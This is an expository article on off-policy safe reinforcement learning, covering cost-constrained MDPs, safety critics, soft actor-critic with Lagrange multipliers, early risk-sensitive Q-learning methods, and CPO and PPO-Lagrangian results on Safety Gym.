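# Off-policy safe Q-learning: safety critics, worst-case risk control in soft actor-critic, and exploration under a cost limit

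## Cost limits, stored experience and soft actor-critic

Off-policy safe Q-learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making program on both old and new experience while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The agent learns by trial and error, and on a real robot or power grid some errors cause damage. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, to measure harmful or dangerous events, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

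One could instead subtract a weighted penalty from the reward, but the weight is hard to choose. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can't tell before running the algorithm whether a given weight will produce the desired balance, and that a fixed weight that happens to give a safe end result ignores what happens during training. A limit is easier to state because it often has a physical meaning. In Yang's example of an electric vehicle, the cost is the electricity each action uses and the limit is the battery's capacity.

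The usual research tasks are more artificial. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems, a robot crosses a flat map towards a goal while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, assign a cost of 1 to every step with an unsafe interaction and, on the harder tasks, allow a total cost of 25 per episode. An episode is one attempt of at most 1,000 steps. The robot may therefore enter hazards, as long as it takes no more than 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5% of a full episode.

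### Constrained Markov decision processes

The formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$, a cost limit $d$, a maximum episode length $T$ and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent does not know $P$, $r$ or $c$ in advance and learns about them by acting. It follows a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

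Run a policy for one episode and add up the rewards: the sum is the return, $Z_r$. Add up the costs and the sum is the cost return, $Z_c$. Both are random, since the environment and the policy both involve chance. The task is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[Z_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Z_c] \le d .$$

The constraint applies to the average. A policy can satisfy it while a good share of its episodes go over the limit.

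To choose an action, the agent needs to know what tends to follow from it, and that is the job of a Q-function. The cost Q-function $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected total of future costs after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Later costs count for less: a cost $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies just below 1. This keeps long sums finite and lets one function serve for every time step. The function obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

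$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\, Q_c(s',a') .$$

The expected future cost equals the cost of this step plus the discounted expected future cost from the next state. If this step costs 1 and the next state has an expected future cost of 3, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is $1 + 0.99 \times 3 = 3.97$. Replacing $c$ with $r$ gives the reward Q-function $Q_r$.

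In tasks of realistic size, the agent approximates these functions with neural networks called critics. The network for $Q_c$ is the safety critic, or cost critic. Training moves its output for $(s,a)$ towards the target $c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, computed from one observed step. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so an error at one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

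### Replay, and the two policies

An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered. It estimates that policy's performance by averaging over its behaviour, so once an update changes the policy, the old samples reflect the behaviour of the previous policy, not the new one. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) complained in *Soft Actor-Critic* that some of the most common algorithms of the time needed new samples for each gradient step, which "quickly becomes extravagantly expensive".

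Q-learning methods can avoid this. A transition $(s, a, r, c, s')$ records how the environment responded to an action, and the record stays true whichever policy chose the action. An off-policy learner stores transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws random batches from it. The only part of the Bellman target that depends on the policy is the next action $a'$, which the learner samples from the policy it is currently learning instead of taking it from the buffer. The policy being learned is called the target policy, and a policy that collected the data is called a behaviour policy. The buffer usually contains data from many successive behaviour policies.

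If the target policy favours actions that are rare in the buffer, the critic has to extrapolate, and nothing in the data corrects its errors. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) give this mismatch between the policy and the buffer as a reason why cost estimates are less reliable off-policy than on-policy.

Because off-policy learning separates the behaviour policy from the target policy, there are two costs to limit. Training cost is what the behaviour policy incurs while collecting data, and test cost is what the finished target policy incurs during evaluation. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, want the same limit $d$ to hold for both, and observe that on-policy methods meet this requirement "naturally" while off-policy methods do not. "Naturally" slightly overstates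 the case. On-policy methods collect data with the same policy that is later evaluated, so a constraint on it covers both costs, but a half-trained policy can still break the limit.

### Soft actor-critic

Most of the methods in this field build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced with no safety constraint in it. The actor is a network that represents the policy: for each state it outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and the agent draws its action from that. The critics judge the actor's choices. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, so that the actor maximises

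$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that spread is worth. (The original papers write α for this weight; here α is the risk level.) The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions, and where two actions look equally good it makes the policy split its probability between them instead of settling on one.

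The version that became standard appeared later the same year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). It trains two reward critics independently and uses the lower of their two values. The actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated value, and some of those estimates are high only by chance. Two critics seldom overestimate the same action, so taking the minimum removes much of the overestimation. For cost, the dangerous error is underestimation.

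One round of the algorithm goes as follows. The agent acts with the current policy and stores the transition. The learner then draws a batch from the buffer and moves both critics towards the target

$$r + \gamma\big(\min_i Q_{r,i}(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a'\mid s')\big),$$

using slowly updated copies of the critics on the right-hand side for stability. Next it changes the actor so as to lower $\beta \log \pi(a\mid s) - \min_i Q_{r,i}(s,a)$, that is, towards actions which combine high value with some remaining randomness. Last, it adjusts $\beta$ so that the average entropy stays near a preset level.

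Off-policy learning can make training on hardware safer because reusing data reduces the number of interactions, and so the chances to break something. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk in 160,000 steps, about 400 episodes or two hours of real time, and they remark that too many falls would eventually damage it. But plain SAC does not limit the harm per step. The training policy also differs slightly from the one that Haarnoja and colleagues test. SAC samples its actions at random in training, while they use the mean action for evaluation, so the two policies can differ in cost even when both come from the same network.

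### From an episode limit to a discounted one

Before a learner can compare $Q_c$ with the limit, the two need the same units. The limit $d$ is a plain sum over an episode, while $Q_c$ is a discounted sum. Yang and colleagues convert one to the other by supposing that the permitted cost arrives evenly, $d/T$ at every step. Discounting and adding up this steady trickle gives

$$\bar d = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \frac{d}{T} = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma^T)}{(1-\gamma)\,T} .$$

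A cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, spread evenly, allows 0.025 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^{1000}$ is practically zero, so the discounted sum is $0.025 \times 100 = 2.5$. The critic's estimates therefore have to stay around 2.5, not 25.

Costs in real episodes do not arrive evenly. Suppose a robot incurs its full allowance of 25 cost units over 25 consecutive steps. The discounted total from the first step is about 22 if those steps come at the start of the episode, but about 0.15 if they begin at step 500. Although both episodes use exactly their allowance, the first would fail the discounted test and the second would pass by a wide margin.

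The formula still mostly works because these algorithms average $Q_c$ over states from the replay buffer, treating each as if an episode began there, instead of evaluating it only at the first step. Averaged over all 1,000 steps, the estimate for the burst at step 500 is about 2.49, which is almost exactly right. The estimate for the burst at the very start is 0.30, far too low, because hardly any steps precede it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equal costs is "not strictly correct", but note that costs often do not appear early in an episode, which is the case where this average is more accurate. They justify using buffer states when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and report that it also works well in practice outside those conditions. The buffer also contains states that only older policies visited, which distorts the average less as training goes on.

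### The Lagrangian

The remaining step is to make the actor respect the limit. The standard device is a Lagrange multiplier, an adaptive price $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost, which turns the constrained problem into

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[ Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_c(s,a) - \bar d) \big].$$

The learner alternates between improving the policy with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed and adjusting $\lambda$ in proportion to the estimated cost above the limit, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(Q_c - \bar d))$, with a small step size $\eta$. SAC already adjusts its entropy weight $\beta$ in this way, so this is a small addition. The resulting method is called SAC-Lagrangian.

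In an invented example, two routes lead to a goal. The fast one has reward value 10 and cost value 4, the slow one has reward value 7 and cost value 1, and the discounted limit is 2.5. Since $\lambda \bar d$ is the same for both routes, the actor's choice between them depends only on $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0.75 and is updated with a step size of 0.1.

| Update | λ | Fast: 10 − 4λ | Slow: 7 − λ | Choice | Excess | New λ |
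|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.00 | 6.25 | fast | +1.5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 6.40 | 6.10 | fast | +1.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 5.80 | 5.95 | slow | −1.5 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 6.40 | 6.10 | fast | +1.5 | 1.05 |

From here the policy keeps switching between the two routes indefinitely. Its average cost is 2.5, exactly on the limit, but every second version of the policy exceeds it. The best policy in this example chooses each route at random half the time, with reward value 8.5, and an entropy bonus would soften the switching. Real training curves oscillate in a similar way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this using control engineering. The multiplier $\lambda$ adds up past excesses, which makes it an integral controller, and such controllers overshoot and oscillate when badly tuned. Liu, Zhang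 and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, still trace oscillation near the limit to the fall in $\lambda$ once the policy has become safe, after which the reward term dominates and may make the policy unsafe again.

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a multiplier that is too small early on allows violations, while one that is too large slows learning.

A wrong cost estimate does more damage than any of this. Suppose the true cost value is 2.6 and the critic's estimate is 2.4. This small error makes $\lambda$ fall at every update when it should rise, for as long as the error persists. Wu and colleagues stress that a reward critic whose estimates are all 0.2 too low still ranks the actions correctly, whereas the learner has to compare the cost estimate with a fixed limit.

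### Four meanings of risk

In this field, "risk" refers to several quantities, and a method can reduce one without changing the others.

The oldest usage is the probability of failure. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods (2019)* gives a strict version, where a policy is $(1-\delta)$-safe if the whole trajectory stays inside a safe set of states with probability at least $1-\delta$. Limiting the probability of failure at each step separately is a much weaker requirement. A policy with an independent 0.1% chance of failure per step gets through 1,000 steps without failing only 37% of the time.

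Where costs accumulate, the concern is more often the tail of the cost distribution. One policy might incur a cost of 20 in every episode, while another incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. Both average 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25 on the mean. If the second earns slightly more reward, a learner that constrains only the mean cost will choose it. This kind of risk comes from chance in the environment and in the policy (aleatoric uncertainty), so more data will not remove it.

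A separate risk is that the critic's estimate of a policy's cost is wrong because the critic was trained on too little data from the relevant states and actions. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data reduces. Wu and colleagues gauge it by training several cost critics from different starting weights and measuring how much their estimates differ. Even a policy whose cost never varies can carry a great deal of this risk if the estimate of that cost is wrong.

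On the harder Safety Gym tasks, Yang and colleagues train for 4.5 million steps, which is at least 4,500 episodes, and then assess each final policy over 100 episodes. A policy can do well in those 100 episodes even if the agent incurred very high costs during training.

In Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, "worst case" refers to CVaR, the mean cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes, not to the worst possible outcome. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 25, one episode in a hundred may cost 70 if the other nine in the worst ten average 20. Meeting the limit also depends on the critic having learned the right distribution. The critic learns the distribution of discounted costs counted from states in the buffer, which only approximates that of whole-episode costs. The method's CVaR does not account for uncertainty in the critic's estimates or for an environment that differs from the one in training.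 Yang and colleagues also say that they cannot ensure a safe training process, and they offer no proof that the method converges.

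## Early Q-learning with a separate estimate of risk, 1994 to 2005

The gap between training cost and test cost appears even in a grid of four rows and twelve columns, which the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) uses to compare an off-policy algorithm with an on-policy one. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between the two are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that a step onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode.

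The off-policy algorithm is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one value for each state and action, and after each step it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The maximum means that the table describes an agent that will take the best-looking action from the next state onwards. The agent that collects the data doesn't always do that. It is "ε-greedy": with probability ε = 0.1 it picks one of the four moves at random, so as to keep learning about all of them. The on-policy algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the agent goes on to take, random moves included.

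The shortest route goes one step up, eleven to the right along the edge of the cliff and one down, for a total reward of −13. Q-learning finds this route, but Sutton and Barto report that its agent then keeps falling off. Ten cells of the route lie directly above the cliff, and the agent takes one step from each. Each step has a 10% chance of being random, and a quarter of random moves go down, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% per step. The agent therefore falls at least once in about $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%, of episodes. The true figure is a little higher, because the starting cell also borders the cliff and random detours add steps along the edge. After a fall the agent has to try again, so it averages about 0.29 falls per episode, which lowers the average reward from −13 to below −40.

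Sarsa's values include the random moves, so cells near the edge look bad, and its agent learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Even the top row takes only 17 steps. Sarsa therefore earns more reward during training, although Q-learning has the better finished policy: with the random moves switched off, its agent walks the edge in 13 steps and never falls. In the terms used here, Q-learning has a test cost of zero and a high training cost. Sutton and Barto add that if ε shrank gradually, both algorithms would end up at the optimal route. That does nothing for the falls that happen before ε is small. (SAC, with its entropy bonus, resembles Sarsa here, because its targets include the policy's own randomness.)

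### Caution built into the values

All the danger in this grid comes from the agent's own exploration, because each move has exactly one result. The first risk-averse versions of Q-learning mostly dealt with something else, chance in the environment. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value can be a treacherous basis for decisions and proposed to judge each action by its worst possible outcome. The algorithm is Q-hat learning. In the reward form that García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give for it, the update is

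$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big).$$

The table starts with values that are too high, and each entry can only fall to the worst result seen so far, assuming the agent acts well afterwards. The method doesn't average results, so it needs no step size.

In an example from Heger, reproduced by García and Fernández, one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but can return as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while another always returns $310 + 2\gamma$. Ordinary Q-learning selects the first policy for its higher expected return. Q-hat learning selects the second, which gives up one unit of expected return to raise the worst-case return by 266.

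But the minimum does not depend on how likely each outcome is. Suppose that every move on the cliff grid has a 1% chance of sliding the agent one cell downwards instead. An agent that walks along the top row, and climbs back up after each slide, falls only if it slides three times in a row, which happens in roughly one crossing out of 100,000. In the worst case those three slides always happen, and they happen again after every return to the start. Staying in the first column and pushing against the wall for ever is safe, since a slide there never reaches the cliff, and gives a return of −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Any attempt to cross has a worst-case return below −100, so an agent that has learned the correct worst-case values never tries to cross.

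Gaskett tested Q-hat learning in a stochastic cliff world in 2003 and got much the same result. According to García and Fernández, the agent did not reach the goal, and Gaskett judged that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Because a Q-hat value can only fall, one faulty measurement lowers it permanently. A rare disaster also has no effect on the table until it has happened in training, so Q-hat learning is too optimistic before the first accident and often too pessimistic after it.

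Heger also proposed a milder version, which ignores the worst returns if their combined probability is below a chosen level α. This excludes the one-in-a-million slide, but it also ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are, whereas CVaR averages over them.

A more gradual kind of caution came from two researchers at Siemens. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, left the reward alone and changed how strongly the learner reacts to surprises. Write the usual error as $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$. Their update is

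$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(1 - \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)\big)\,\delta, \qquad -1 < \kappa < 1 .$$

At κ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. At κ = 0.5, the update multiplies negative temporal-difference errors by 1.5 and positive ones by 0.5, so the learned value settles below the mean.

An invented bet pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 5 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.4, so a risk-neutral agent accepts it. The learned value $q$ settles where the weighted errors cancel. At κ = 0.5, this gives $0.5 \times 0.9\,(1 - q) = 1.5 \times 0.1\,(q + 5)$, so $q = -0.5$ and the agent declines. It declines whenever κ is above about 0.29. At κ = 0.9 the value is about −3.1, and as κ approaches 1 it approaches −5, the worst outcome.

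Neuneier and Mihatsch showed that the new equations have exactly one solution for each κ and that the table version converges to it with probability one, though more slowly as κ nears either extreme. The full proofs followed in 2002. They tested the algorithm on an artificial share whose price tends to rise but becomes more likely to crash the higher it gets. The agent chose between the share and cash, with a fee for buying in. As κ increased, the agent learned to buy in fewer situations. At κ = 0.9 it bought in only five of the combinations of price and holdings. At κ = 1, the pure worst case, it never bought, because the price can always fall, and Neuneier and Mihatsch called this policy useless in practice.

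The moderate settings of κ did better. Neuneier and Mihatsch simulated 10,000 trajectories for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 from a starting point where a crash was likely. Higher κ reduced the losses and made no significant difference to the gains. An investor would want this result, and a penalty on variance can't deliver it because it penalizes gains as well as losses. However, the test covered only one toy market, and κ has no natural unit, so an investor who can tolerate a 5% chance of a loss can't work out the right κ from that figure.

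Gaskett's own remedy, pessimistic Q-learning, mixes the best next action with the worst. With $p$ for the degree of pessimism (Gaskett's letter is β), the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\big((1-p)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + p \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Gaskett's rule takes the minimum over the agent's own next actions, not over the possible outcomes of a move, and is the only one of these three updates to address the original cliff. Each move in that grid has only one outcome, so Q-hat learning and the asymmetric weighting both end up with the same edge route as Q-learning. Gaskett's rule lowers the value of moving along the edge because stepping off is one of the actions available there. Five steps from the goal, the best next action is worth −5 and the worst is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the steps from the start to the goal.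 The first full update changes the value of moving into that cell from −6 to −16.8 with $p = 0.1$, and to −60 with $p = 0.5$.

At ε = 0.1 the real chance of stepping off the cliff is 2.5%, so $p = 0.5$ overstates it twentyfold. Unsurprisingly, learning with $p = 0.5$ in Gaskett's stochastic cliff world was about as pessimistic as Q-hat learning, although the agent did sometimes reach the goal.

### A second value function for the probability of failure

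These three methods all combine reward and danger into a single number, so after training, a value of −60 could mean that the route is long or that it is likely to end in a fall. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) separated the two. In its formulation, some states are fatal, the risk of a policy is the probability that it ever enters one, and the goal is to find the best policy whose risk stays below a threshold ω that the user chooses. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) developed this into a full algorithm, with "error states" in place of fatal ones.

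The device that makes it work is a second signal. Let the cost $c$ be 1 on the step that enters an error state and 0 on every other step, and let the episode end there. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of failure. A probability has thus become an expected sum, and Q-learning can estimate expected sums. The learner keeps two tables and updates both after each step:

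$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big],$$
$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \eta\,\big[c + Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

Both lines use the same next action $a^*$, the one with the highest combined value $Q_\xi(s',a) = \xi\, Q(s',a) - Q_c(s',a)$, where $\xi \ge 0$ sets the weight of reward relative to risk. The second line has no discount factor, so $Q_c$, a tabular safety critic, estimates a plain probability that the learner can compare with ω without the conversion a discounted critic needs.

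To choose the weight, the learner starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk matters, and finds the safest policy it can. It then raises $\xi$ in small steps as long as the estimated risk stays within ω. Since only the ratio of the two terms affects the choice of action, $1/\xi$ acts as the Lagrange multiplier λ, and starting at $\xi = 0$ corresponds to starting with an infinite λ. The search therefore approaches the limit from the safe side, unlike one that starts with a low λ.

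Suppose a fast route earns 10 and fails 8% of the time, a slow route earns 7 and fails 1% of the time, and the risk threshold ω is 5%. The combined values are $10\xi - 0.08$ and $7\xi - 0.01$, so the agent takes the slow route until the weight ξ passes about 0.023. It then switches to the fast route, which raises the risk to 8%, so the learner returns to the last acceptable weight and gets a reward of 7 at a risk of 1%. Taking the fast route four times out of seven would earn about 8.7 at a risk of exactly 5%, but Geibel and Wysotzki search only for deterministic policies. They describe the algorithm as a heuristic.

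Geibel and Wysotzki applied their learning algorithm to the control of an industrial feed tank upstream of a distillation column. Liquid flows into the tank at a randomly varying rate, and the controller sets the outflow, which should stay close to the rate that suits the column. The tank's liquid level and the concentrations in the mixture must stay within set bounds, and the system enters an error state if any bound is broken. Engineers had already solved a version of the problem by optimisation with limits on the probability of a violation, but only under restrictive assumptions about the system. The learning algorithm found good policies and still worked when they relaxed some of those assumptions, because it learns from samples of the tank's behaviour and doesn't need a model of it.

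The variance of the return, which many earlier methods used as the measure of risk, can be zero even for a policy that crashes in every episode. García and Fernández cite Geibel and Wysotzki for the general point that a policy with small variance can still carry a large risk.

García and Fernández also object to the error-state method. One objection is that any method which distorts the action values no longer represents what the actions are worth in the long run. This applies to the asymmetric weighting, but seems not to apply to Geibel and Wysotzki, who keep the two tables separate and combine them only to pick an action. Another objection is much harder to answer: the agent has to enter error states repeatedly before it can estimate the probability of entering them. Measuring a 1% risk to within a fifth of its value by simple counting takes about 2,500 episodes, of which about 25 end in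 failure. These failures don't matter on a simulated tank, but on a helicopter, the survey's main example, they rule the method out unless the knowledge of risk comes from somewhere else. The threshold ω therefore limits the risk of the finished policy but not the number of failures during training.

Even so, the separate estimate with a threshold is the approach that lasted. A user can set a tolerable probability of failure without knowing the scale of the rewards, and can check it afterwards by counting failures. The agent also doesn't have to refuse every action that could conceivably end badly, since a one-in-100,000 chance of a fall adds only 0.00001 to the risk. A separate estimate also has other uses, as in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which trains a deep network as its safety critic. The general framing is still current. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*,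 Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) define the field's goal as finding the best policy among those that satisfy a safety constraint. *Learning to be cautious* (2025), which aims to make agents careful in unfamiliar situations, likewise describes constraints as a common way to specify safe behaviour.

### Borkar's actor-critic

Geibel and Wysotzki adjusted their weight by trial and error. In the same year, Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, gave a mathematical account of how a learner can adjust the policy and the weight on cost, a Lagrange multiplier λ, at the same time. The critic learns fastest, the actor much more slowly, and λ much more slowly again. The critic can therefore be treated as fully trained at each actor update, and the actor as optimal for the current λ whenever λ is updated.

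That last condition justifies the simple rule of raising λ when the cost is over the limit. A change in λ affects the objective directly, because λ weights the cost, and indirectly, because the policy responds. By the envelope theorem, which Borkar took from mathematical economics, the indirect effect vanishes to first order at the best policy. The direct effect is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, which the learner can measure. Borkar used this to prove that the scheme converges for problems small enough to store in a table and for costs averaged over an unlimited run.

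The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time, with the one for λ shrinking fastest. The earlier two-route example breaks that condition, as does any deep method that keeps its step sizes fixed. The theorem also does not cover neural networks. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, moved toward them by introducing the first actor-critic for several constraints that uses function approximation instead of a table. Borkar's critic evaluates the policy that is acting at the time, so the convergence result covers on-policy learning but not a learner that draws its data from a replay buffer.

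## Why most constrained methods are on-policy, 2017 to 2020

Borkar's proof covers a critic that evaluates the policy currently acting, and the best-known constrained methods for neural networks also used such a critic. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to respect the cost limit, not just the final one, because each intermediate policy acts in the world to gather data. Their algorithm, CPO, was the first general-purpose method for constrained problems with a guarantee that each update would nearly satisfy the limit.

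### Constrained Policy Optimization

The difficulty is that the learner has to judge a policy before running it. It has data from the current policy $\pi$ and is considering a changed policy $\pi'$. Let $V_c(s)$ be the expected future cost of following $\pi$ from state $s$. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)$ is then the extra future cost of taking action $a$ first. If $J_c$ is a policy's expected discounted cost, an exact identity connects the two policies:

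$$J_c(\pi') = J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\rho^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, with later states discounted. The learner has no states from $\pi'$, so CPO uses the states that $\pi$ has just visited, $\rho^{\pi}$, instead. This gives the surrogate cost. The recorded actions also came from $\pi$, but the learner can correct for that by weighting each one by $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$.

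The substitution works only if both policies visit much the same states. If $\pi'$ turns more often into a corridor that $\pi$ seldom entered, the surrogate includes the extra cost of the turn but gives almost no weight to what $\pi'$ does differently inside the corridor. CPO therefore keeps each change small by requiring the average KL divergence between the policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to stay below a small number $\delta$. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region. Each update searches that region for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is within the discounted limit $\bar d$.

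Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost after such an update satisfies

$$J_c(\pi') \le \bar d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_c(s,a)]\big| .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting $\pi'$ choose a single action.

Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$ in their experiments, which makes the last term about $5{,}630\,\epsilon$. If the new policy's choice in the worst state adds one unsafe step, then $\epsilon = 1$ and the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 5,630. But with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$. For a limit of 10, the bound is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.034. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 with $\epsilon =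 1$ would require a $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, about 30 million times smaller than theirs. The $\delta$ actually needed is larger, because $\epsilon$ also shrinks as the two policies get closer. Still, they had a version of the update that does guarantee the limit, and they set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical.

CPO therefore has to be judged by how it behaves. The working algorithm approximates the reward and cost as linear in the network's weights, solves the resulting small problem, and shortens the step if the surrogate cost is still too high. If the policy is already so far over the limit that no step in the trust region would fix it, the algorithm uses the next step only to reduce cost. In most of the experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which meant within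 20 steps for the more complex robots.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) reports experiments with simulated robots. Some earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle, and others collected apples among bombs. The comparison method used a Lagrange multiplier with the same trust region as CPO. CPO's cost settled close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, it kept roughly to the limit until about update 350 (some 35 million steps into training, at 100,000 steps per update), when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. CPO avoids this lag by calculating a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one.

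### PPO-Lagrangian and the Safety Gym result

The ranking changed in 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Safety Gym has 18 constrained tasks for three robots, and the map layout changes every episode. The paper compares CPO with two Lagrangian methods. One builds on TRPO, the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO extends. The other builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler on-policy algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each fresh batch. This version of PPO stops early if the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the batch.

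PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier $\lambda$ to PPO. It updates $\lambda$ by comparing the average episode cost in each fresh batch with a limit of 25. For the two simpler robots, a batch was 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes.

The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with three runs per task, as fractions of the values for unconstrained PPO. The third column shows how far cost exceeded the limit at the end of training. The last column is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps.

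| Method | Return | Final excess cost | Training cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO broke the limit on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods approximately kept to it. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier result, which one of them had co-written, and they attribute the violations to CPO's approximations. The two results are not fully comparable, because Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure prediction that had brought CPO closer to the limit in 2017. They also tuned the settings by hand and warn that each method might perform better with other settings.

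The Lagrangian methods were safer but earned much less reward. On the six tasks with the four-legged robot, Doggo, the return was 0.00 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.05 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Those robots mostly stayed safe by making almost no progress on the tasks. Unconstrained PPO learned to make Doggo walk, so the robot was not too hard to control.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also addressed CPO's weak point, replacing its approximations and computationally intensive matrix inversion with a simpler update. It reported better performance, with the limit still approximately satisfied. The method is also on-policy.

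### The advantages of fresh data

PPO-Lagrangian had low training and final costs (last two columns of the table) because the policy it constrains is also the one that acts. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should count all of the agent's experience, not only separate test episodes.

Fresh episodes also let the learner measure cost directly. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, which is a fifth of the limit. That is imprecise, but the average is as likely to be too high as too low, and the next batch provides a new one. The learner can also compare the average directly with the limit, because neither is discounted. A cost critic's estimates are less noisy, but they depend on its own earlier estimates, so an error can last through many updates. In practice, the estimates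 also tend to be too low.

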